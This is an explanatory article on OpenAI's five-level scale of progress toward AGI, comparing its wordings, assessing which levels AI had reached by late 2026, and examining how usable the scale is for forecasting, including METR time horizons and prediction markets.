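# OpenAI's five-level scale of progress toward AGI and its use in forecasting

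## What the scale says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. The physicist Mark Gubrud was among the first to use the term, in a 1997 research article. Fortune (2025) observed that people still agreed on little about AGI beyond what the letters stand for. There is no agreed test for it. AGI differs from ordinary software in its generality, which is the range of tasks a system can do, as distinct from how well it does them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess.

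In July 2024 the press reported that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was tracking its progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a scale of five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks the levels without measuring how far apart they are. A forecaster can attach a date to each level, but whether the scale is fit for forecasting depends first on what the levels mean. There is little public information about that, mostly one news article, a five-line document and some remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

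### The charter definition

OpenAI defined AGI six years before its five-level scale became public. Its charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the charter to April 2018 and found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

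To meet this charter definition, a system must work largely on its own and do better than people at most work that has economic value. The charter does not list that work, so it is unclear whether physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing count, or whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. The definition does clearly require breadth, so a system that excels in only one field cannot meet it.

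The definition of AGI had practical consequences. In the same charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply it, someone would have to forecast an event that the charter defines in eleven words. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also had terms that depended on AGI, until the companies dropped them in April 2026.

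Another page on OpenAI's website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work.

### The meeting of July 2024

According to the business news site PYMNTS, OpenAI's leaders presented the levels to staff at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported them on July 11. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving* relied mainly on an OpenAI spokesperson, who described what executives had told employees at the meeting. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels, which the company considered a work in progress. It planned to share them with investors and others outside the company, gather feedback from employees, investors and its board, and possibly adjust the levels over time.

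Bloomberg presented the scale as OpenAI's latest effort to help people understand its thinking about safety and the future of AI, though none of the five descriptions mentions safety. Bloomberg reported no tests, thresholds or target dates, and nothing in its article suggests that OpenAI designed the levels for outsiders to score.

Executives told the staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 but close to Level 2. They also demonstrated a research project involving GPT-4 that OpenAI thought showed some new skills close to human reasoning. An unnamed person familiar with the discussion described the demonstration, but OpenAI's spokesperson would confirm only that the company is always testing new capabilities. At about the same time, Reuters reported on Strawberry, an OpenAI project to build AI that reasons at a human level, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*. Strawberry became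 o1, which Altman placed at the beginning of Level 2 that September, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024).

Outsiders soon began to link predictions to the levels. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, compared the scale with recent forecasts from people in the industry. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, expected PhD-level AI within a year and a half. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, thought that AI agents would not act reliably until GPT-6, two generations away. The Decoder equated Suleyman's agents with Level 3, but Bloomberg's description of that level mentions only acting for several days, which is a different achievement from acting reliably.

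### Two wordings of the five levels

Two wordings of the levels circulate, both made public by Bloomberg. One comes from a short OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced and Axios transcribed. The other is the fuller description in the body of Bloomberg's article.

| Level | Short text of the OpenAI document | Fuller account in Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can interact with people in conversational language |
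| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Systems that do basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate-level education and no access to tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | AI that can do the work of an organization |

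The wordings agree at the two ends of the scale but differ in between. For Level 2, the short text doesn't limit the problems or specify which humans the system is compared with. The fuller account limits the tasks to "basic" ones, which makes the level easier to reach, but compares the system with an unusually well-educated person, which makes it harder. It isn't obvious which version is harder to satisfy. A system might match someone with a doctorate on basic problems and still fall well short of ordinary specialists on difficult ones.

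The two versions of Level 3 differ in duration. A program that books a restaurant table would meet the short text's definition, because it has taken an action. Under the fuller account, the system must be able to keep working for several days, though Bloomberg did not report whether it must finish the job or how often the user may step in to help.

The gap between the short text and the fuller account is arguably widest at Level 4. The short text describes AI that can "aid in invention", which software can do by running calculations for a human inventor. Chemists and engineers had such software long before 2024. In the fuller account, the AI comes up with innovations itself. Someone using the short text could therefore date Level 4 many years earlier than someone using the fuller account, even if they agree on the facts. Both versions use the same phrase for Level 5, but neither specifies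 the organization's size or line of business, so it could be a corner shop or a space agency.

Press accounts often mix the two wordings. The Decoder described Level 3 in terms close to the short text, but it described Level 4 as AI that can make new inventions, which is closer to the fuller account. People who read about the scale secondhand may not know which wording they are seeing.

### Why OpenAI wanted levels

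Altman explained the reason for the scale in October 2024 at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, when chief product officer Kevin Weil asked him on stage how close AGI was. Altman recalled that OpenAI could once easily tell that each new system was not AGI. A robotic hand that solved a puzzle cube could do one thing, and so could a program that played the video game Dota. With o1, he said, it had become harder to tell. "We have this levels framework, because the word AGI has become so overloaded," he said, according to the transcript published as Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). He then listed the five names, adding the word "roughly".

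Altman later gave much the same account. At a symposium in November 2024, Altman said the yes-or-no question of whether something is AGI "became too coarse as we get closer", as quoted by Newsio (2025). In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that the levels were meant to give "more specific grounding" on where the company stood; PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* summarizes that interview. By the summer of 2025 Altman was playing down the question itself, and said at a conference that even the same person will often define AGI differently at different times, according to AI Magazine (2025).

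Altman's own remarks at DevDay show a weakness in this reasoning. He described AI progress as a "smooth exponential" and expected that people looking back would disagree about when AGI had arrived. His example was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He said it had once seemed a very clear milestone, but AI went past it during a fuzzy period and hardly anyone cared. The scale's five thresholds could blur in the same way.

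Axios had similarly objected in July that phrases such as "human-level problem solving" could prove as hard to define as AGI, in which case the AI companies were only replacing one vague term with another. This seems right for Level 2, but less so for the fuller wording of Level 3, which includes "several days", a length of time that can be measured. Five rough levels also still give more information than a single threshold. For example, saying that OpenAI has working chatbots but no working agents is more specific than saying it has not yet reached AGI.

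### Where AGI falls on the scale

In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, published in Fortune the day after Bloomberg's report, Sharon Goldman (2024) pointed out that the term AGI appears nowhere on the list. She asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 5, at Level 4 once AI had helped with an invention such as a cure for cancer, or perhaps at a Level 6 still to come. She also could not find a place on the scale for superintelligence, which OpenAI had described as AI more intelligent than all humans put together. Bloomberg's article describes agents as the third tier "on the way to AGI", which implies only that AGI is somewhere above Level 3.

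The Decoder's answer was Level 5, because it took that level to correspond to the charter definition. But the match is loose. A system that could do all the work of an insurance brokerage but was worse than people at most other jobs would reach Level 5 on a lenient reading and fall far short of the charter definition. The reverse could also happen, if AI systems outperformed individual workers in most occupations but could not coordinate well enough to run a company. The charter definition refers to a share of all economically valuable work, which none of the five levels does. Level 5 may also set a higher bar than what many people mean by AGI, since organizations routinely do things that no single person could.

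Altman's remarks suggest a lower threshold for AGI, around Level 4. At DevDay, he said a Level 3 system would feel surprisingly capable, but most of the audience would probably still not call it AGI, "though maybe some of you would". He said a very important part of having AGI was a system that can really increase the rate of scientific discovery, which sounds like Level 4, an innovator. He then named a further milestone, an AI materially better at AI research than all of OpenAI. That would be something like Level 5, with OpenAI as the organization.

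In the January interview Altman went further and said that one could find people who would call each of the five levels AGI, including Level 1, the level of the original ChatGPT. Axios came close to this view in its first report, which described the scheme as five levels "of" AGI. OpenAI itself has given some support for calling Level 2 AGI. In October 2026 the home page description it supplied to search engines described AGI as "a system that can solve human-level problems", which is nearly the same as the scale's short description of Level 2, "reasoners". A line of website metadata is weak evidence, but it shows how little OpenAI's wording in one place limits its wording in another.

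A forecast of "AGI by 2030" is different from a forecast of "Level 5 by 2030", and OpenAI has given no rule for converting one into the other.

Goldman suspected that the vagueness suited OpenAI. The company might be avoiding the word AGI because it had come to frighten people, and being close to Level 2 made OpenAI look neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead. Meanwhile, its board kept the power to decide when AGI had arrived. Goldman presented this account of OpenAI's motives as conjecture. It is compatible with Altman's statement three months later that the word had too many meanings, since OpenAI could have had both reasons to avoid it.

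In April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI or mention the five levels.

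## What counts as reaching each level

Each level has a weak reading, the least its wording could reasonably require, and a strong reading, the most it could reasonably require. Level 1 is easy to judge because ChatGPT could hold a conversation when OpenAI released it in November 2022. The wording doesn't limit the levels to OpenAI's systems, so those of rivals such as Anthropic also count.

### Level 2: reasoners

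A system counts as a reasoner on a weak reading if it solves many kinds of written problems about as well as an educated adult. A strong reading requires it to match people with doctorates on the difficult problems of their own fields, without failing easy ones.

Altman became more confident about o1 within weeks. McKay reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level Three AI* that, at a T-Mobile investor event in September 2024, Altman called o1 the "GPT-2 stage" of a new kind of model. This was modest praise, since GPT-2 was an early language model whose stories did not quite make sense. At DevDay in October, he said that OpenAI had "clearly" reached Level 2 with o1. He described it as a very smart model that could do impressive things but cited no test result.

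*OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024), a video commentary, made a reasonable case for the weak reading. The commentator, who created SimpleBench, a reasoning test on which AI models then did worse than people, argued that it was by then easier to devise a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult gets wrong than to do the reverse. The video also described a mathematics professor who got a new and correct proof from the smaller o1-mini after 43 seconds and found it more elegant than the human one.

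The doctorate standard is harder to assess. The same commentator conceded that o1 made "plenty of embarrassing mistakes", and reported that o1-preview scored only 7.7% on SciCode, which tests models on writing code for real scientific research problems. That score is limited evidence against Altman, because some of the problems reproduce methods from Nobel Prize-winning studies, and the commentator thought SciCode a better test of Level 4. SimpleBench is stronger evidence against him, because the standard that Bloomberg reported concerns "basic" problems, which a person with a doctorate rarely fails.

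That standard also rules out tools for the person but not for the AI, so a model that can run code may be compared with a chemist who has no calculator. This matters more for the models that came after o1. In *OpenAI LIVE* (2025), a host of the online technology show TBPN recalled asking o3 Pro to estimate the height of a desk from a photograph and watching it write about a thousand lines of code to do so.

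OpenAI's o1 seems to have met the weak reading in September 2024. AI met the strong reading in mathematics and theoretical computer science by October 2026, when it settled a question that specialists had been unable to answer since 1999. Nobody has shown that AI meets the strong reading across all fields.

### Level 3: agents

Taking an action is a very easy requirement to meet. Latent Space recorded that, at the same DevDay, an OpenAI engineer demonstrated a voice assistant that phoned a strawberry seller (played by the engineer), asked about flavors and prices, and ordered 400 chocolate-covered strawberries for the venue. This meets the weak reading, but Altman told the same audience that Level 3 still lay ahead, so he must have had something more demanding in mind.

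Altman described handing an agent a job and having it "think for the equivalent of multiple days of human effort". He measured the job by how long a person would need for it, which forecasters call a time horizon, whereas Bloomberg's wording refers to how long the agent runs. An agent could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Altman expected people to give agents a month's work and get it back in an hour, and an agent that fast might never need to run for several days.

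Ordinary use provides some evidence on Altman's measure. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that a language model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The figure counts requests whether or not Codex completed them. The agents fall short on Bloomberg's measure, because OpenAI described them as working on their own for "minutes or hours". The heaviest 1% of users inside the company logged more than 60 hours of agent work a day, but only by running many agents in parallel.

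A better test is the rewriting of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, largely with a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5. One engineer supervised the job, which covered about 535,000 lines and took 11 days. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand. The AI work cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*.

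The main translation took only about two days of that, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner ran four groups of 16 Claudes, and every batch of changes went through two reviews for faults. When the translation was finished, none of the code compiled, meaning the computer could not yet turn it into a working program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Willison found that the Rust version was running on millions of devices by July.

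AI agents worked for several days on a user's behalf, and the result went into everyday use. That satisfies Bloomberg's wording. It does not show that agents meet a stronger reading, which would require them to work without help and do as well in most office jobs. Sumner reorganized the work when it ran too slowly, and Willison admired the "extremely sophisticated" engineering behind the whole process, including its trial runs. Programming also suits agents unusually well because a compiler reports many mistakes immediately, while a lawyer drafting a contract has no comparable check.

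Neither wording refers to reliability, though users care a great deal about it. The creator of SimpleBench would have trusted an o1 agent with a credit card only if it was 99.99% accurate. In 2024, Altman thought agents were close to being able to control a computer, but that making them safe and trustworthy would take longer.

### Level 4: innovators

On the weak reading of Level 4, AI only has to aid invention, and software did that before OpenAI wrote the scale. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, has helped biologists since 2021.

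General-purpose models took longer to become useful in research. In August 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told TBPN that some mathematicians build theories, while others solve the well-defined problems those theories produce. He expected models to contribute first by solving problems, and said OpenAI was trying to move them toward building theories. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic said he had solved a famous problem with Claude's help (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Such help still counts as aid, though it is much more impressive than running calculations.

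The strong reading requires AI to invent something by itself. The best evidence that AI has done so comes from October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* switches and a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying all the settings can take 2^*n* steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. Researchers had found faster methods, but their running time still grew exponentially, and according to the hypothesis, this was true of every possible method.

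Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method for solving 3-SAT in 2^*o*(*n*) steps, where *o*(*n*) is a quantity that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. The method also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem. Anthropic also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and Claude is the paper's only named author, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 noted in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026). The website hosting the paper lists the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

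The refutation meets the strong reading for one kind of innovation, solving a problem that people had already posed. Impagliazzo and Paturi stated the hypothesis in 1999, and hundreds of papers had since relied on it, so researchers already knew the question was worth answering. If an innovator must also decide what is worth investigating, which is closer to Chen's theory building, the refutation does not show whether the level has been reached.

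A case from biology is more disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mestre suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September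 2026).

To score Level 4, a forecaster would need to know whether the CRISPR-like finding was new and whether the AI worked alone, and both are disputed. It would also help to know what the enzymes do, which was still unclear in early October. A computer can't check who deserves credit for an idea the way it can check a proof in Lean. The finding is therefore poor evidence for the strong reading, even if it proves to be important biology.

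### Level 5: organizations

Chen described Level 5 in August 2025 as "organizational AI", meaning collections of agents that work together toward a shared goal, as people do in a company. He expected the agents to specialize, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether a group of them would do better than "one single big brain". Chen's description concerns how the AI is arranged, whereas the published wording, "the work of an organization", concerns what it gets done. A single system that ran an airline would meet only the published wording, and a few dozen agents working together on a spreadsheet would meet only Chen's description.

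A weak reading consistent with both requires a group of agents to complete an assigned project that would otherwise occupy an organization. The Bun rewrite qualifies if a small team counts as an organization. A project by Axiom Math is a more convincing example. Dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that the agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Axiom Math's staff chose the project and directed the agents.

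Coordination may be less of an obstacle than many people expected. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches management, admitted to having wrongly assumed that people would have to design how groups of agents work, much as they design a company. Mollick concluded instead that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do". Coordination also matters for the economy. According to *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), coordination thresholds, and not only the skill of individual systems, set off economic transformation.

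None of this amounts to running an organization, which many readers take Level 5 to mean. Griffin (2024) put that reading in the title *The 5 steps OpenAI thinks will lead to AI building and running companies*. An organization has to find customers, decide what to spend and keep going when circumstances change, with no end date. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined a central AI, a "mega-Sundar" named after Google's chief executive, that learns from every customer conversation and engineering decision and constantly makes specialized copies of itself. The hosts of TBPN discussed a social media post that proposed a more modest test for AGI, which was whether an AI could learn to run a gas station for a year without scientists first collecting gas station data. One person on the show did not care how the AI learned the job, as long as it ran the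 gas station well. That attitude seems right for Level 5, which concerns the work done, but not for AGI, because AGI requires generality.

No AI had publicly passed even the gas station test by December 2026, and people at OpenAI were still writing about firms that combine humans and AI. *The future of the firm*, by Asirvatham and Mokski, considers how AI might enter a company beneath, beside or between its human employees. OpenAI hosts the essay, but the views are the two writers' own. According to a Korean summary, Park's *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), the essay is about a period of transition, not full automation. In one scenario, each employee ends up as the board of directors of a small firm of AI accountants, lawyers and managers. The AI would do much of an organization's work, but people would still be in charge.

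### Which readings AI had met by December 2026

| Level | Weak reading | Met? | Strong reading | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Reasoners | Solves many kinds of written problem as well as an educated adult | Yes, from September 2024 (o1) | Matches people with doctorates on hard problems in their own fields, without failing easy ones | In mathematics and theoretical computer science, by October 2026; not shown across all fields |
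| 3. Agents | Takes any action for a user | Yes, by October 2024 at the latest | Works for days without help, in most kinds of office work | In part: several days of programming under supervision, by July 2026 (Bun) |
| 4. Innovators | Aids invention | Yes, before the scale existed | Invents or discovers something important by itself | In mathematics and theoretical computer science, from October 2026; disputed in biology |
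| 5. Organizations | Many agents complete one large project that people set | Yes, by July 2026 (Bun) or October 2026 (Axiom) | Runs an organization | No |

### Whether each level requires the one below

The numbering suggests each level builds on the one before. If so, anyone who doubts that AI will soon reach Level 3 should doubt Level 4 even more. At DevDay, OpenAI's leaders gave a reason to think Level 3 builds on Level 2. Weil said reasoning makes agents possible because a model can break a hard problem into simpler ones and act on them. Altman added that the best reasoning models would also make the best agents.

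The argument does not extend easily to Level 4. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation or run errands, yet it aided discovery so much that two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. On the weak readings, AI therefore reached Level 4 before Level 1. AlphaFold is not a counterexample on the strong readings, because biologists decide what to do with its predictions.

Mathematics is harder to explain away because general-purpose models did the work. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told TBPN that models could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Asked why agents had been slower to arrive, he said OpenAI "kind of had working" agents that operate a computer. Even booking a flight was difficult because the right choice depends on preferences, such as whether the traveler will accept an extra layover.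 Writing a proof doesn't require guessing people's preferences or having access to their email. By October 2026 AI had refuted a famous hypothesis, but nobody had shown that it could handle most office jobs for days without help.

Defenders of the scale can reply that the levels were meant to describe the order in which OpenAI expects its general models to develop, not to state a law. On this reading, AlphaFold falls outside the scale because it does only one thing, and OpenAI's own record fits fairly well. ChatGPT came out in 2022 and o1 in 2024. Codex became the main AI tool in every department of the company around April 2026, and the refutation followed that October.

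This reply deals with AlphaFold, but it makes the numbering less useful to forecasters. The order in which one company expects the levels to arrive is not evidence that a later level can't be reached before an earlier one. For instance, slow progress on office agents would be little reason to expect AI discoveries in mathematics to come later. The Bun rewrite, which meets a lenient version of Level 5, also came before the refutation that meets a strict version of Level 4.

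## How well the scale works for forecasting

A forecast can be scored only if it has an event, a date, resolution criteria (written rules for what evidence would settle it) and a judge. OpenAI's scale gives a rough event for each level, and a forecaster can add the date. But OpenAI has published no resolution criteria and has not named a judge, so "Level 3 by the end of 2027" can't be scored until someone supplies both.

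A fully specified question about Level 3 might ask whether an AI agent on public sale will finish at least half of a set of 50 office jobs by December 31, 2027. Each job would be one that takes a professional three days, the agent would get no help after its first instructions, and an independent firm would check the results. All of these choices are open to objection, and the thresholds of three days and half the jobs are arbitrary. But people who answered the question differently would at least be disagreeing about AI rather than about the meaning of "agent".

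### Forecasts made with the levels

Altman used the scale to make a forecast at the T-Mobile event in September 2024. According to McKay, he said the jump from Level 1 to Level 2 had taken a while, but Level 2 would lead rapidly to Level 3. He gave no date. On the weak reading, under which any action counts as Level 3, the forecast came true within weeks, when the voice assistant at DevDay ordered strawberries in October.

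The forecast looks wrong under Bloomberg's wording, which requires several days of action. The clearest public case of such action is the Bun rewrite, which happened up to 22 months after o1. The step from ChatGPT to o1, which Altman thought had taken a while, was about as long.

In January 2025 Altman made a similar forecast without naming a level. He wrote on his blog that 2025 may be the year the first AI agents "join the workforce", as Fortune reported. According to Futurism, he added that they would "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, marks this forecast as missed. By August 2026 the site had settled five forecasts, four of them as misses.

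The verdict seems fair for companies' output but harsh on the rest of the forecast, since some programmers were already handing work to agents in 2025. The best evidence on output is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that the company's median researcher was using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. If agents had not yet changed most researchers' days at OpenAI, they had probably not changed the output of many other companies. Altman also said only that the change "may" happen, which no outcome can contradict, and the forecast can't be scored properly because he gave no probability.

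A third forecast comes close to Level 4. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI predicted that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was also "pretty confident" of having systems that could make more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond, though it said it could be wrong.

OpenAI's prediction that AI would be able to make very small discoveries in 2026 came true. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A month later AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a significant discovery that came more than a year ahead of OpenAI's date of 2028. This doesn't strictly falsify the forecast, which concerned what systems would be able to do from 2028 on, but anyone who had planned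 around that date would have been unprepared.

Altman expected agents too early, at least on the stricter readings, while OpenAI expected important discoveries too late. A forecaster therefore can't correct the company's predictions by adding a year or two to each.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In early November 2026, two forecasters consider the statement "AI will reach Level 4 by the end of 2026". They agree about what AI can do, so for each of three readings of Level 4, they give the same probability that the statement will come true. They disagree only about which reading the judge is likely to use, so they weight the readings differently.

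| What the judge takes Level 4 to require | Probability on that reading | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI aids invention | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| AI solves an important open problem by itself | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| AI picks its own questions and makes important discoveries in several fields | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| **Overall forecast** | | **78%** | **43%** |

Each overall forecast is the sum of each weight times its probability. For Ana this is 0.40 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20, or about 0.78. Ben's weights give about 0.43. The 35-point gap comes only from the wording, so the judge could close it by clarifying the wording in one sentence, while learning more about AI would not help Ana or Ben close it.

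The wording also makes the scores misleading. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A lower score is better. If the judge uses the strictest reading and rules no, Ana scores 0.61 and Ben 0.18. If the judge uses the most lenient reading and rules yes, Ana scores 0.05 and Ben 0.32. Either way, the better score goes to whoever guessed the judge's reading better. Asking three separate questions would fix this, and Ana and Ben would then give identical answers.

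### Why nobody can extrapolate the levels

OpenAI's scale is ordinal, meaning it fixes only the order of its levels. Numbering them 1, 2, 7, 8 and 40 would convey the same information, so a line drawn through the dates of past levels has no meaningful slope. Someone who took the 22 months between ChatGPT and o1 as the normal pace would have expected Level 3 in July 2026, Level 4 in May 2028 and Level 5 in March 2030. The July date fits the Bun rewrite only by luck. The refutation that meets a strict version of Level 4 followed about three months later, well before May 2028.

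The time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does have units. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model it fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

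Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. A model with a horizon of one hour is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a person an hour.

METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. Reaching an eight-hour working day would take about 3.3 more doublings, which the seven-month trend put in early 2027. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so progress had been faster than the trend predicted. A forecaster could calculate the error and shorten the doubling time, but the five levels don't allow this kind of correction.

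That February estimate also shows the method's main weakness. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Most of the tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, far below what most employers would accept. At 80%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was only about 15 minutes. A long horizon in software is weak evidence of generality, since a model could program for days and still be poor at negotiating a lease.

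OpenAI also described progress by task length in its November 2025 forecast, noting that in a few years AI had gone from software tasks that take a person seconds to ones that take more than an hour. It expected tasks of days or weeks "soon". That forecast still lacks a date and a success rate, but task length can be measured.

### OpenAI's research goals

OpenAI has also stated goals that are more specific than its five levels, because they have dates and are narrower than "innovators". On a livestream in October 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported.

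On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. It defined this as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement came with several measurements:

- By mid-August, agents in the research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, their total had been lower than the humans'.
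- The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot.
- Agents succeeded more often in July than in January at tasks of several levels of difficulty. Even so, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

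Most of these figures measure how much researchers use agents, not how good the agents are. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 workdays as research "output", but the number counts running time, so eight hours of failed work add as much to it as eight hours of successful work.

The success rates are more useful. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. The definition allows for human direction, so an agent can meet it even with frequent interventions. It also sets no minimum success rate, so an agent that completed one in ten of the longer tasks could arguably qualify. OpenAI's claim is plausible under this lenient definition.

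OpenAI and Kahn describe the 2028 goal differently. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI act as people intend). Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions. A careful forecaster would give Kahn's version a lower probability. OpenAI could settle which version counts by publishing criteria well before March 2028.

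### OpenAI as author and judge

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen the intern goal, defined it, measured it and graded itself. The same objection applies to the five levels, and OpenAI also gains from a favorable verdict. Ars Technica argued in July 2024 that the scale was best seen as a communications tool for attracting investors, because it expressed OpenAI's ambitions and did not measure technical progress.

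By September 2026, OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds.

The best reply is that anyone can use a published scale, and OpenAI has no special right to decide when AI reaches its levels. Some of the strongest evidence for Levels 3 and 4 comes from its rival Anthropic, whose models rewrote Bun and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Readers can check the refutation by computer without trusting either company. OpenAI also has not always claimed as much as it could. Altman told developers in October 2024 that Level 3 still lay ahead, and the intern announcement included the unflattering figure on interventions.

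This reply works for public achievements but not for anything that happens inside OpenAI. Outsiders can't count how often its agents need human help. Forecasters also can't simply discount the company's claims, because OpenAI may also want to avoid looking alarmingly far ahead, as Goldman suspected. It is sensible to treat OpenAI's measurements as evidence and have someone else decide whether a forecast came true.

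### Betting on an announcement of AGI

Two of the largest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, instead relied on OpenAI's own word by offering contracts on whether it would announce AGI. Traders buy and sell these contracts, which pay a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 13 cents implies a probability of about 13%.

According to Struct, a website that displays the market's trades, Polymarket's contract pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that OpenAI has created AGI. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. Kalshi's rule, as reproduced on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, requires OpenAI to announce that it has attained AGI and relies on OpenAI for verification. Neither rule defines AGI or needs to, because both depend on an announcement.

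Traders thought an announcement in 2026 was unlikely. In April 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 15% chance of one that year, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Polymarket's price in June implied about 12% or 13% for 2026. The Polymarket market was small, with 504 traders and about $78,000 in total trades, so its price is only a rough guide to informed opinion. Forecasts of AGI itself can be quite different. According to The Information, traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, thought AGI was equally likely to arise before or after 2036.

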